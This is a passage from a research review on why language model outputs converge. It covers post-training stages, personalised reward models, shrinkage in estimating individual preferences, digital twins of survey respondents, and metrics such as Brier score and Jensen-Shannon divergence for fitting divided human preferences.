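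Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters in a plot of 25 models' metaphors about time, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

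They also collected an unusually large number of human judgements per item. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs. Annotators often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers compared the average judgements with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores matched human judgements less closely when people rated answers as similar in quality and when people disagreed.

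Part of that drop would occur even with a perfect scorer. If people like two answers equally and 25 of them vote, the recorded share for one answer will typically miss 50 per cent by about ten points, and no scorer can predict that chance difference. When answers are selected for similar quality, most of the differences that remain are due to chance. The comparison also uses average ratings, so it cannot show whether a reward model would predict a 60/40 split as 60/40. The test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier is better evidence on that point, because it found that reward models predicted too strong a preference on pairs that divided people.

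### The reassessment

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the main findings using some of the original answers and 9,000 new ones. The new answers were metaphors on twelve topics, written by 15 mostly more recent models.

A language model identified what each of the 750 new replies about time compared it to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. Some replies used several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. In 2,150 of the original study's replies, the river's share was 90.2 per cent and weaving's was only 3.3 per cent. Both sets therefore have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, not two clusters.

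If anything, this correction makes the answers look more concentrated. Of the 617 new replies that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river. Much of the tail of less common metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several options, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared alone. Of the twelve topics, time produced the least variety within individual models, which made it an unusually favourable example for finding narrow answers.

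The second criticism is that answers to the same question can exceed the similarity threshold while expressing different ideas, because they share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a length. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this by pairing answers from the original study that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and one about a thief who steals hours. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. The share of same-question pairs above 0.8 in the original study was still two to three times as high, at 61.2 per cent, even with min-p sampling, which is supposed to increase variety.

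On average, the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models. Drawing 50 answers at random would give about 22 models, and if each model's answers were completely distinct, all 50 would come from one. Eight is hard to interpret without knowing the equivalent number for a reasonably varied set of writers.

The original study had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that favour this metaphor might be reproducing a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

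They also questioned whether the remedy must come from training. Jiang and colleagues treat sampling methods as part of the solution but argue that relying on them leaves too much to users. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a provider can change the prompt without involving the user. Asking models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of dimensions a model's answers occupied, one measure of their variety, from 17.4 to 28.9. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48 per cent to 34 or 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the labelling model could classify fewer answers under these rewordings, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not establish whether the answers remained as good.

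Models repeat themselves a great deal, often with the same dominant idea. The new answers had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, close to the original result, so the newer models still have this problem. But the two-cluster description is inaccurate, and the 0.8 threshold exaggerates how often answers express the same idea.

### Comparisons with human writers

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, provide some of the missing evidence from people. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection that included answers written by volunteers, usually about three per prompt. Twenty-three open-weight models each answered every prompt 50 times. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people.

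One person answering repeatedly might also sound repetitive, so it is fairer to compare different models with different people. In that comparison, the models' average similarity was 0.750, still higher than the human figure, and the gap appeared in every language except Basque. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, which could affect similarity. Cutting texts to 500 characters barely changed the results for single models, but Davey and colleagues did not run that check on comparisons between models.

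In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) found that stories by ten models were consistently more alike than human stories written for an online forum, using both human judgements and automatic measures. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid did not make the stories meaningfully more varied, so prompts that increase variety in one-line metaphors may do little for plots.

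These comparisons make it unlikely that models merely reproduce the variety of human writing. They don't show that anyone's preferences are missing, because people may like reading things they would never write. For example, a reader who enjoys the river metaphor loses nothing if models stop using the weaver metaphor.

### Before and after each training stage

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chatbot. It now often has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation, and the third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Several developers have released the model produced by each stage, so researchers can see which stage makes the answers less varied.

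Karouzos and colleagues tested two versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, Think, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. They measured how much 16 answers to each prompt differed in meaning. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OLMo 2 to choose between options in stated proportions, such as 70 to 30, and measured how much of its output would have to change to match them. Ziaei gave models descriptions of people who had answered the World Values Survey and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the people's own answers.

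| Measure | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept, Olmo 3 Think | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Variety kept, Olmo 3 Instruct | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Distance from requested proportions, OLMo 2 | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Spread relative to people's, Llama 3.1 70B and Tulu 3 | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

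Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in three of the four rows. Preference optimisation removed a further 23 points from Olmo 3 Instruct but only four from Think, which had little variety left. In Ziaei's survey test, preference optimisation slightly increased the spread. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety by how poorly a language model could predict one answer given the others, and found that it fell at every stage of OLMo 2's training.

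The comparison with the base model is the weakest part of this evidence. A base model does not follow instructions, so Ziaei had to give it the survey questions as text to complete, while the other models received them in a chat format. She also took each model's most probable answer, which hides any minority view that would sometimes appear in its answers.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic survey questions. The models answered in their own words, as a member of the US public or of a particular group, and an AI judge sorted the replies into the survey's options. The base models' answers were closer to real opinion in every comparison. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, the share of answers that would have to change to match real opinion was 27 per cent before post-training and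 43 per cent after. But by this measure, the base models came closer than an even spread across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons, so their variety matched public opinion only roughly.

Post-training also widened the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The base models showed these differences at about 70 per cent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model can therefore produce caricatures, giving narrower answers overall while exaggerating what divides people.

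The models still contained information about minority views. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option, the post-trained models were generally more accurate than the base models. Jang and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions. Asking once for the percentages gave an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 from combining the answers of 100 simulated people.

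### Causes other than lost minority preferences

Supervised fine-tuning comes before any preference training, so any narrowing it causes cannot come from treating minority votes as noise. The later narrowing in Olmo 3 is also poor evidence for that explanation. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the model's preference pairs came from a method called Delta Learning and from GPT judges, so the training signal did not record how people had voted.

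They attribute much of the loss to the example answers. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million answers from two other language models and lost 62 per cent of its variety. The developers then made the Instruct version by retraining the Think version on answers from more sources, which recovered a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. A chatbot trained to imitate only a few sources will sound like them, whatever its users prefer. Jang and colleagues also found that the average distance from the requested proportions rose from 0.20 for Mistral 7B to 0.45 for its instruction-tuned version, whose developers describe no RLHF stage.

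The dominant ideas may come from pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) asked the base model Llama 3.1 8B to complete a metaphor about time and got varied answers. When "Sure! Happy to help." was put before the same request, 87 per cent of the model's metaphors compared time to a river. The model had received no post-training, so the phrase must have brought out a tendency it learned in pretraining.

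They then fine-tuned this base model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test, yet the model settled on favourite comparisons for four of five topics. Adding one example of an already common comparison made that comparison more common. Adding "time is a sandwich" once had no such effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn it. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplifies what the model learned in pretraining. However, the experiment covers only metaphors on five topics, and a commercial fine-tuning set is far larger.

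Training can also narrow answers when every acceptable answer earns the same reward. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems with several correct solutions and used a program to recognise each solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of problem with three algorithms. In 14 of the 15 combinations of problem type and algorithm, two correct answers were less likely to differ after training. Of 128 Python problems, the model solved 73 in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

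This process involves no human preferences, majority or minority. The result also doesn't follow from the formula for the optimal policy, which leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded answers unchanged. D'Aliberti and colleagues attribute it to a feedback loop in which a slightly more common solution appears more often during training and so is reinforced more often. Storing one example of each solution the model finds, and training on them all equally, increased both variety and accuracy.

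Some of the variety that models lose in post-training consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to measure how much of the loss came from narrowing among correct answers. The share was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, and less than 10 per cent on one of the coding tests. On creative writing, both post-trained versions lost about 63 per cent of the base model's variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories more than 97 per cent of the time. Questions of opinion have no correct answers, so the Think version's 78 per cent loss on prompts from PRISM could include both incoherent replies and real points of view.

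### Isolating the preference stage

A researcher could isolate the effect of preference labels by training several copies of one fine-tuned model on the same prompts and pairs of answers, with the same algorithm and beta, and changing only the labels. The answers in each pair should differ mainly in one respect, such as length. To test whether the minority's choices are real preferences, the researcher could have the same people vote repeatedly and check for inattention.

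In the earlier example, 60 per cent of votes favoured short answers and beta was 0.1. A copy trained on the recorded votes should give short answers 98.3 per cent of the time. A copy trained with every label reversed should give long answers just as often, and one trained on random labels should stay at 50 per cent. If pretraining or a shared style causes the narrowing instead, all three copies should drift in the same direction.

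Training a fourth copy on majority verdicts would show the effect of discarding the minority's votes. The effect would be hard to detect at a beta of 0.1, because the first copy, trained on all the votes, would already give almost only short answers. At a beta of 1, the first copy should give short answers 60 per cent of the time and the fourth nearly always. The researcher would need to count short and long answers directly, since embedding similarity could rise or fall without a change in their proportions.

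None of the before-and-after studies above makes this comparison, because the prompts, answers and training method all change between stages. The toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues comes closer, but it varied the amount of data along with the labels and did not measure how often each group got the kind of answer it preferred.

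## Models of individual people and the pull towards the group type

A chatbot that treats all readers alike cannot suit both those who want short answers and those who want long ones, so personalisation seems the obvious remedy. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposes reward models that adapt to each user.

How much personalisation helps depends on why people are divided. Let p be one person's probability of preferring the short answer, and m the average of p over the population. A system that cannot tell people apart can give readers the answer they prefer at most max(m, 1 − m) of the time. A system that knows each person's p can raise this to the average of max(p, 1 − p). In the 60/40 example, the rate rises from 60 to 100 per cent if each person always prefers the same kind of answer. If everyone has a p of 0.6, the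 rate stays at 60 per cent, and the system still reaches it by giving only short answers. Personalisation can therefore undo the damage from pooling, but a system that maximises each person's satisfaction one reply at a time will still treat their more frequent preference as their only one. The system also has to estimate each person's p, usually from very little data.

### Why the best guess resembles the group

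Suppose a service wants to estimate how much detail a person likes, on a numerical scale. Members of her group differ around the group's average with variance t. Each observation of her behaviour equals her true preference plus noise with variance s, so the average of n observations has noise variance s/n. The service combines this average with the group's:

estimate = group average + w · (her average − group average)

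The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² · t + w² · s/n

The term with t is the cost of ignoring how she really differs from her group, and the term with s is the cost of trusting noisy data. The error is smallest when its derivative is zero, which gives

w = t / (t + s/n)

With t = 1, s = 4 and n = 2, the weight on her own data is one third. The expected squared error is then 0.67, compared with 1 for the group average alone and 2 for her own data alone. Shrinkage therefore improves the estimate on average. The group average counts as much as four (s/t) of her own observations.

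The same calculation distorts the picture of the population. Within a group, the estimates have a variance of w · t, or 0.33, while the members' real preferences have a variance of 1. Shrinkage leaves the differences between groups intact, because a service can estimate a group's average accurately from its many members. If those differences contribute a variance of 0.25, group membership explains 20 per cent of the real variation (0.25 out of 1.25) but 43 per cent of the variation in the estimates (0.25 out of 0.58). Taken together, the estimates make group membership look more than twice as important as it is, even though each one is the best guess for that person.

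| Observations per person | Weight on the person's own data | Variation in estimates explained by group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 43% |
| 6 | 60% | 29% |
| 20 | 83% | 23% |
| 100 | 96% | 21% |

The pull towards the group average most distorts the estimates for people far from that average. With two observations, someone whose true preference is 2 units from the average has an expected estimate only 0.67 units from it. A similar pull may explain why Ahn and Lin's film specialists received recommendations more conventional than the films they watched.

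Ambivalence increases the pull because it makes a person's choices vary, and the formula counts all variation in her choices as noise. If s is 8 for someone who is torn between short and long answers, the weight on her own data falls from one third to one fifth. A service that measured each person's consistency would treat her as more typical of her group than a decisive person with the same average.

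A developer who wants to simulate a population can avoid the distortion by drawing each person's preference at random from the distribution of values that the person's data allow, instead of using the single best guess. If preferences and noise follow normal distributions, this restores the variance to 1 and the share of it explained by group membership to 20 per cent. But it doubles the expected squared error for each person, from 0.67 to 1.33, so the single best guess is still better for serving individuals.

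### Three kinds of personal reward model

The simplest personal reward model learns only from one person's comparisons. In the terms above, w is 1, so nothing pulls the model towards a group, but it needs a lot of data from each person. The alternatives also use other people's choices.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) adds a user model that turns information about a person, such as an identification number, into a vector called an embedding. The reward model combines this vector with the text to produce a score, and the two models are trained together on everyone's comparisons. New users share a generic embedding, so a given text initially gets the same score for all of them. This is the case of zero observations in the table.

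They also prove that when two groups disagree, a single shared prediction fits the smaller group worse, and that the gap widens as the larger group grows. If 60 per cent of people always prefer one option and 40 per cent always prefer the other, predicting a 60 per cent chance of the first option for everyone is off by 40 percentage points for the majority and 60 for the minority. With a split of 90 and 10 per cent and a shared prediction of 90 per cent, the errors are 10 and 90 points.

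Barreto and colleagues instead assume that people judge answers by the same features but weigh them differently. The reward of answer y to prompt x for person h is

r_h(x, y) = v_h · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the answer, v_h lists how much the person values each feature, and the dot stands for the inner product. Nobody has to name the features, because training finds those that best explain the choices of many raters. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the personal weights, which takes few comparisons. The formula has the same form as matrix factorisation, so a single vector could again fail to represent two separate tastes, the problem that led recommender researchers to propose several vectors per user.

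To test the method, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70 per cent of her other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not help either, which suggests that a model trained without knowing who made each choice does not learn the features that divide people. But the simulated users weighed features exactly as the formula assumes and never made mistakes. In a harder test, the researchers used existing reward models as the users, and the method usually equalled or beat the alternatives.

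In their theoretical results, the bound on the error approaches zero as the number of raters grows, but not as each rater supplies more comparisons. A million comparisons from the same thousand people would not show what matters to kinds of people missing from that thousand. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. But one comparison per rater is almost nothing from which to estimate anyone's personal weights, so a developer has to compromise between recruiting more raters and collecting more comparisons from each.

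### Minority users and newcomers

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with opposing preferences for expertise, informativeness and style. In Personal-LLM, eight reward models stand in for eight users. TL;DR contains real people's judgements of summaries, and the researchers used those of the five most prolific annotators.

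Learned user embeddings had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, up to 6 per cent above the second-best method, a separate model for each person. But the separate model did best for the one minority user in Personal-LLM, who agreed with the majority verdict on only 33 per cent of pairs. It preserved this user's preferences, while user embeddings did so only partly and a single reward model for everyone failed to capture them. Using data from other people raised average accuracy but represented the person who resembled them least less faithfully, as one would expect from the shrinkage formula.

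The benefits were clearest with simulated users. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36 per cent. On TL;DR, nearly all methods performed about equally well, probably because the five annotators each agreed with the majority on 81 to 87 per cent of pairs, leaving little to personalise. The simulated users were also perfectly consistent, which probably makes separate models look better than they would with real people.

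Methods for new users have to work with little data. Dong and colleagues tested each method with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new user. Group preference optimisation, which trains a module on many users to predict a person's preferences from a few examples, came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on about 100,000 comparisons per person. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using one model for everyone.

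A real user may not supply even 30 comparisons. PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, is one of the main sources of such data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports that removing its least active users left 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each. If each conversation counted as one observation in the example above, a person's own data would get a weight of 60 per cent.

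In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately personalised reward models predict the choices of minority and majority users. They used two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP, with common and rare styles of preference.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
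| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Learned user embeddings | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight for minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so a score near 34 per cent means the model tends to predict the majority's choice for people who want the opposite. Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden description of each user from their choices, did no better for minorities than ordinary training. Group preference optimisation had the lowest minority score on Personal-LLM, although it adapted best to newcomers in the earlier benchmark. Both results can be true if most of those newcomers resembled existing users.

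PAFO, the researchers' own method, starts with a model trained on everyone and fine-tunes a copy for each minority group. A single final model then learns to reproduce, for each comparison, the score difference from the model for that person's group. Like many group-level rewards, PAFO requires group labels during training, but it doesn't need them in use. It raised minority users' accuracy by less than two points compared with giving them more weight. Its advantage was clearer on DSP, where giving the minority more weight lowered the majority's accuracy by more than two points, while PAFO lowered it by almost nothing. On Personal-LLM, a 16-point gap between minority and majority users remained.

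Larger general reward models do not reliably close such gaps. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model identified the user's preferred answer 66 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. The 20-billion-parameter version did so 63 to 67 per cent of the time.

Fitting a model closely to one person can also weaken its other abilities. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a general reward model on individual users from the two simulated datasets, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 per cent. One person's comparisons contain little information about how to check a proof or refuse a dangerous request, so some pull towards a shared model protects abilities that the person's data do not cover.

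### Digital twins of survey respondents

A digital twin is a language model given extensive information about a real person and asked to answer new questions as she would. Because the real person can answer the same questions, researchers can directly test how much the model has learned about her beyond what is typical of her group.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 experiments with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. The participants had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. GPT-4.1 then answered the experiments' questions for each participant, using all of these earlier answers, only 14 demographic facts, or no personal information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, divided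 by the range of the scale. A one-point gap on a seven-point scale gives 0.833.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures how well the model predicts who will score higher than whom. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate themselves 2 and 4. A model given only their backgrounds might answer 3 for both, while a model also given their personal answers might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point each time, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. Still, a correlation of 0.20 is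 weak. The correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of a twin with full data differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's, by 0.175 from those of a twin with no personal data, and by 0.132 from those of a twin with only demographic facts. Peng, Gui and colleagues conclude that twins are too close to the underlying model and rely too heavily on demographic stereotypes.

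This evidence is less damning than it sounds, because even the best possible estimates are pulled towards the group. Under the shrinkage formula with a weight of one third, the best estimate is typically 0.58 units from the group average and 0.82 units from the person's true preference. The best estimate is typically closer to the group than to the person whenever the weight is below one half. Low spread is also expected, because predictions that minimise squared error and correlate at 0.20 with people's answers should have only a fifth of the human spread. Twins with full data should also resemble those with only demographic facts, because the full data include those facts.

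The weak correlation is harder to excuse. Peng, Gui and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any configuration was 0.232. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Shrinkage could explain the political pattern, because moderates are nearer the average, but it doesn't obviously explain the patterns for education and income.

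### When personal data help more

A better test of stereotyping is whether group membership predicts the twins' answers more strongly than it predicts people's. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and views, and participants also completed surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered General Social Survey questions as each participant, without seeing that participant's answers to those questions.

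| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the participant | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5%, two weeks later |
| Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Given only demographic facts, the model was barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone, which would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time. The attitudes it predicted also followed ideology more than twice as closely as real people's attitudes do. As in the shrinkage example, group membership explained too much of the variation. Interviews and surveys removed a little over half of this excess.

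Park and colleagues repeated the stereotyping test of Peng, Gui and colleagues. Twins based on a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves agreed with a demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more than with the participant, while twins based on interviews and surveys agreed with the participant 3.6 points more than with the prediction. Training also helped. A smaller open model reached 75.2 per cent accuracy when fine-tuned on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, but only 62.2 per cent when demographic facts replaced the interviews and surveys.

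Personal data did not always help. In economic games played for real money, twins given interviews and surveys predicted people's choices no better than twins given demographic facts. The fine-tuned models had slightly lower errors in the games, but only because they predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

The choice of questions may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues removed questions that substantially repeated others, yet the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng, Gui and colleagues often put people in unfamiliar situations, where their earlier answers were less informative. In the formula, an observation closely related to the question has less noise, so it deserves more weight.

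Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found direct evidence that the relevance of facts about a person matters. When they predicted answers to a personality test, a selection of closely related facts about each person worked nearly as well as all the available information, while demographic facts did much worse. Their digital twins also gave answers that were too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high scores, which is the pattern shrinkage would produce.

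*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports a more favourable result from Germany, using twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey. The best correlation was 0.59, almost three times the figure of Peng, Gui and colleagues. With one of the three models, full personal data raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over no data, compared with 1.4 points in the earlier study. But the study provides little evidence about preferences, because only 3.8 per cent of the test questions concerned attitudes, values and personality. Most were about work, housing, income, migration and similar matters, where one fact about a person often implies another.

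A realistic spread of answers does not prove that the twins capture individual differences. With only basic demographic facts, the twins' answers varied on average 98 per cent as much as people's, yet their correlations with those people's answers ranged from only 0.25 to 0.36. Most of the spread therefore did not follow real differences between individuals. Some of it may have been random, and some may have come from exaggerated differences between groups.

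### When models exaggerate the group

Shrinkage makes members of a group look too similar but leaves the differences between groups at their true size. A language model can also exaggerate those differences. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models roughly doubled the gaps between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. Doubling every gap in the earlier example would raise the variance between groups from 0.25 to 1, so group membership would explain 75 per cent of the variation in the estimates instead of 43 per cent.

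In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) devised a test for exaggeration in free text. They define a simulated person's text as a caricature if a reader can tell it from a default text (individuation) and it overstates the traits that set the person apart at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). Individuation alone is not enough, because people with different backgrounds may have good reason to answer differently.

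The test uses three sets of texts from the same model. In the first, the model writes about a topic as a particular kind of person, such as a nonbinary person writing about computers. In the second, it writes about the same topic simply as "a person". In the third, it writes as the nonbinary person without a topic. To measure individuation, the researchers train a classifier to distinguish the nonbinary persona's texts about computers from the default person's. If the classifier does no better than chance on new texts, there is no caricature.

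To measure exaggeration, they find the words that best separate the texts with no topic from those with no particular identity. Embeddings of these words define an axis that runs from the topic to the identity. Writing c for a set of texts' average cosine similarity to this axis, the score is

[c(identity and topic) − c(topic only)] / [c(identity only) − c(topic only)]

If the similarity is 0.1 for texts with both the topic and the identity, −0.2 for texts with only the topic, and 0.4 for texts with only the identity, the score is 0.5. Those texts with both are halfway between a normal discussion of computers and a general statement about being nonbinary.

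Cheng and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4 with 15 personas, generating 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health than for specific questions. When asked to write about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, GPT-4 focused on identity, but when asked to write as the default "person", it wrote about the devices.

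These comparisons are all between texts by the same model, so the score does not show how far the model's texts differ from what real members of a group would write. It can also miss stereotypes. The texts GPT-4 wrote as a woman scored low on exaggeration, yet Cheng and colleagues found gender stereotypes in them. For example, when given no topic, the female persona praised a new vacuum cleaner for making cleaning easier.

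The strength of *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) is that it compares models with real people. Wang and colleagues tested four language models in studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. The models misportrayed groups, by giving an inaccurate picture of their members, and flattened them, by showing too little of the variety within a group. Wang and colleagues also object that prompts naming an identity can essentialise it, or treat it as if it determined what a person thinks, and this objection would remain even if the models' answers were more accurate.

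They attribute the misportrayal and flattening to how developers train language models, so they do not expect newer models trained the same way to overcome these problems. Park and colleagues provide some support for this. When given only demographic facts, Claude Opus 5.5 produced answers with 70 per cent of the spread of people's real answers, whereas the much older GPT-4o produced almost the full spread.

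## Measuring how well a model fits divided preferences

Researchers most often judge a preference model by its accuracy, the share of recorded choices in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Accuracy cannot detect sharpening, in which a model exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose people choose a short answer over a long one 60 per cent of the time. One model predicts a 60 per cent chance of that choice, and another predicts 99 per cent. Both give the short answer the higher score, so both are 60 per cent accurate.

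Scoring rules that use the predicted probability can tell these models apart. If a model gives the short answer a probability of q and people choose it with frequency p, then on average

log loss = −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

Brier score = p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q²

| Predicted chance of the short answer | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 60% | 1.85 | 0.39 |

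Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score, and a model does best on average under either by predicting the true proportion. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate it, while the Brier score for a single choice never exceeds 1.

The Brier score also equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the division among people, and no model can reduce it. The second is the model's error, which is zero for the model that predicts 60 per cent. A model that predicts 80 per cent for a pair that people split 90 to 10 has a much better score, 0.10, even though its prediction is ten points off. Scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same choices.

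### Reward margins and vote shares

To isolate a reward model's own error, an evaluator needs several votes on each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted share, q, which the evaluator compares with the recorded share from n votes, p̂. The average of (q − p̂)² overstates the model's error because it includes chance variation in the votes. Halpern and colleagues prove that for their ensembles this variation adds the same amount, on average, whichever ensemble is tested. That amount is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share, and the evaluator can subtract an estimate of it, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1). With one vote per pair, the estimate is undefined because n − 1 is zero.

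Evaluators who have only one vote per pair can instead group pairs by the model's prediction. Where it predicts that about 60 per cent of people prefer the first option, about 60 per cent of the votes should go to that option. But a useless model can pass this check. If 90 per cent of people prefer the first option in half the pairs and 30 per cent do in the other half, a model that always predicts 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated overall but 30 points off on every pair.

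Well-calibrated margins don't guarantee a well-calibrated chatbot. Training with a beta of 0.1, for example, turns a correct margin of 0.41 in favour of short answers into a chatbot that gives short answers 98.3 per cent of the time. To measure what users receive, an evaluator has to count how many of the chatbot's answers are short.

### Distances between answer distributions

When a question has fixed options, evaluators can compare the shares of people who choose each option, P, with the model's shares, Q. Two common measures are

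total variation = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Total variation is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for their distribution to match that of people's answers. Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when the model never gives an answer that some people choose. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance.

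A model's predictions can be close to a group's overall distribution of answers and still omit a minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that predicts 60, 30 and 10 has the same total variation but includes all three answers. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.040 for the first model and 0.007 for the second, but even 0.040 looks small on its scale. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting results for rare answers separately.

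Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. Moving a tenth of the answers from "strongly agree" to "agree" is penalized as much as moving them to "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance accounts for order by multiplying the share of answers that moves by how far it moves.

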